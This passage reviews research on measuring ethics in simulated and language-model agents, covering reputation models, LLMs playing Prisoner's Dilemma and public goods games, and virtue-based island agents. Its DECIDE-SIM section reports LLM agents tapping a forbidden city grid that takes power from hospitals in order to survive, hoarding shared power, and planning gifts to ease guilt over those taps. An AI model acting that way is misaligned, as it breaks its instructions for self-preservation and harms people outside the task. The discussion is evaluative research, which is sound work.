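Another approach is to judge acts by their kind. Hegde and colleagues gave each simulated agent 100 units of resources and had it interact repeatedly with its neighbours. Most interactions are a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents choose a level of cooperation from 0 to 1. In 5% of cases, an agent instead gives 20 units to a neighbour or steals 20 from one. Neither act changes the total resources, so a utilitarian who looked only at the immediate result would have no reason to prefer giving to stealing.

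The agents prefer it because they are programmed to. The neighbour involved and 80% of the population hear about the act, and their opinion of the agent rises by 0.01 after a gift or falls by 0.03 after a theft. After a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's opinion of the other rises by 0.004 if the other cooperated by more than half and falls by 0.004 if it didn't. That opinion also rises by 0.002 if the pair's total payoff was positive and falls by 0.002 otherwise.

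With Hegde and colleagues' payoffs, the total is positive whenever either player cooperates at all, so an agent that contributes nothing still earns the utilitarian credit if its partner contributes a little. The game between exploiter and exploited has the same fault, and only the part of the formula that depends on the agent's own act corrects it.

In one experiment, 250 agents had probabilities of choosing a gift over a theft that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The unethical agents' early lead lasted 88 iterations with the opinion changes given above. It lasted 165 iterations when opinions changed less (0.006 for gifts and 0.008 for thefts) and 54 when they changed more (0.02 and 0.05).

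Hegde and colleagues suggest that agents with a good reputation prosper because others cooperate with them more and rob them less. The program builds in both tendencies. An agent sets its level of cooperation by averaging its neighbours' opinions of its partner, and it prefers to rob rich neighbours that it thinks badly of. The experiment therefore shows how quickly honesty benefits agents in a society that reliably rewards it, but it does not show that societies will reward it.

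Another result supports the consequentialist reply. In a population of 100, mostly thieves, making the ten most ethical agents more generous steeply raised total resources. Gifts and thefts don't directly change the total, so the increase must have come from what happened afterwards, presumably through greater cooperation.

### Cooperation with a moral story attached

Backmann and colleagues measured conduct and payoff separately. Their language models played a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool. The games were set in stories about users' privacy, business partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly, and companies choosing between a harmful cleaning product and a safe one. Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected, so no model could do well just by having more cooperative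 opponents.

The payoff score places each round's payoff on a scale from the worst to the best that the model could have got, given the opponent's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always scores 0 and defecting always scores 1. In the public goods game, the score falls in proportion to the contribution. The payoff score and the cooperation score should therefore add up to 100%, and the published averages nearly do (76.3% and 24.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.9% and 91.5% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B). Backmann and colleagues report that models earned less when they cooperated more, but this follows from how they defined the two scores. Raw payoffs would have shown how much the models gave up by cooperating.

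The cooperation score also counts retaliation as immoral. A model that simply copied its opponent's previous move would cooperate with the cooperator and defect against the defector, scoring about 50%, the same as a model that tossed a coin. The study also measures how often a model's move matched the opponent's previous one. On that measure, the copier would score 100% and the coin-tosser 50%. Claude-3.7-Sonnet had the highest figure, 76.1%, with a cooperation rate of 55.8%, so some of its defections were probably replies to an opponent's defection. Neither measure shows whether a broken contract morally justifies breaking it in return.

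Act measures have a clear advantage when the victims are not players. In the stories about privacy and the cleaning product, defecting harms users or the environment, which have no payoffs in the game. Adding up the two companies' profits would miss this harm, but the cooperation score at least records that a company caused it. Most models cooperated least in the privacy story and most in the contract story, where only the partner suffers.

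### Counting forbidden acts

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) study harm to outsiders with a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same language model try to survive for 13 turns while losing one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or give power to one another. They can also tap a city grid for 10 units at a time, but they are instructed not to and warned that this takes power from hospitals and homes. The main measure is how many times they tap the grid.

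When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5. The battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5. When power is plentiful, each agent starts with 30 and doesn't need to draw any. The table gives averages over ten runs for six of the 11 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Taps, power plentiful | Taps, power scarce | Survival, power scarce (%) |
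|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash would rank first if we measured only the agents' own power or survival. Its groups took 360 units from the grid, although they needed only 10 more than they started with, and the battery held those 10. Ranking the models from fewest taps to most almost reverses the order.

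But the count is also incomplete, because it ignores how agents share power. The published figures imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups used up the whole battery, although more than half of their agents shut down. The agents must have divided the power unequally, and those with some to spare gave none away. Taking twice a fair share and leaving a companion to shut down is not on the list of forbidden acts, so these groups have an almost perfect score.

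The experiment also shows how counting good acts can miss the intentions behind them. In one condition, the instructions told agents in advance that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after giving or receiving power. Some agents then planned to tap the grid and give power away afterwards to ease the guilt. In another condition, agents saw a message about guilt only after they had tapped. When power was scarce, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid about equally often in both conditions (8.5 and 8.2 times per run), but it made 5.5 gifts with the advance instructions and only 2.3 with the later messages. Counting gifts would therefore make the agents with advance instructions look more generous, even though some of their gifts were part of a plan to tap the grid. The gifts also went to other agents, not to the hospitals.

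### Character

Virtue ethics judges an agent's character rather than its individual acts. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave simulated agents three virtues, each a number from −1 to 1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. The agents live on an island and cross bridges to find food. They may fall into the water, go hungry or need directions, and their virtues determine how they respond when others ask for help.

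The agents adjust their virtues according to what they count as a good life. Selfish agents value only their own food and safety, while others want praise and try to avoid blame. A third group combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a "moral exemplar", a more successful agent with the same aims. The table shows Stenseke's results converted to deaths per cycle in a population of 100, with new agents replacing the dead.

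| Agents' aim | Deaths without exemplars | Deaths with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | – |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Agents that wanted praise became reckless and selfless, and more of them died than in the group with mixed aims. A group could therefore score higher on attempted rescues even though more of its agents die. Copying an exemplar made the selfish agents worse, because the exemplar was the agent that had been best at being selfish.

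Stenseke's agents have characters, but the main measure of success is still an outcome, the death rate. Stenseke considers the charge that this is "consequentialism in disguise" and replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its acts. This reply accurately describes how the agents work, but it doesn't explain why one character is better than another.

The rescue rule makes the charge harder to dismiss. The strength of the current varies from −1 to 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than that strength. The chance of success is (1 − current)/2, and if the attempt fails, both agents drown. If nobody else would help, an attempt reduces the expected number of deaths whenever the current is below 0. The level of courage that minimises expected deaths is therefore 0, which is also Aristotle's golden mean, halfway between cowardice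 and recklessness. Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate leaves out other values, such as equality, freedom, respect and justice.

### Who decides which acts are ethical?

Every measure based on acts requires someone to decide in advance which acts are good. Mohammadi and Yavari list this as a limitation of their study, and Spronck and Berendsen's fixed labels had the same weakness. A label can also be too broad. DECIDE-SIM's combined measure of prosocial behaviour adds the rate of gifts to the rate of messages and invitations, and the messages may include threats. When power was scarce, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 without making any gifts, while GPT-4o-mini, which gave more often than any other model in the main comparison, scored 0.25. A gift also counts as cooperation when the power was taken from a hospital.

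Agents can cooperate to do harm. Suppose two sellers agree to keep their prices high, and the payoffs for keeping or breaking the agreement are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither seller ever breaks it, their cooperation rate is perfect, but competition authorities would want them to defect for the customers' sake. A game about keeping an honest contract can have the same payoffs, so a researcher has to judge whether cooperation is ethical from the situation the game represents.

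Researchers can make such decisions easier to challenge by publishing what the agents did as well as the scores. Mohammadi and Yavari released the logs of all 570 of their simulations. Readers can use these logs to count other acts they also consider transgressions, such as taking 5 units from the battery when each agent's fair share is 2.5.
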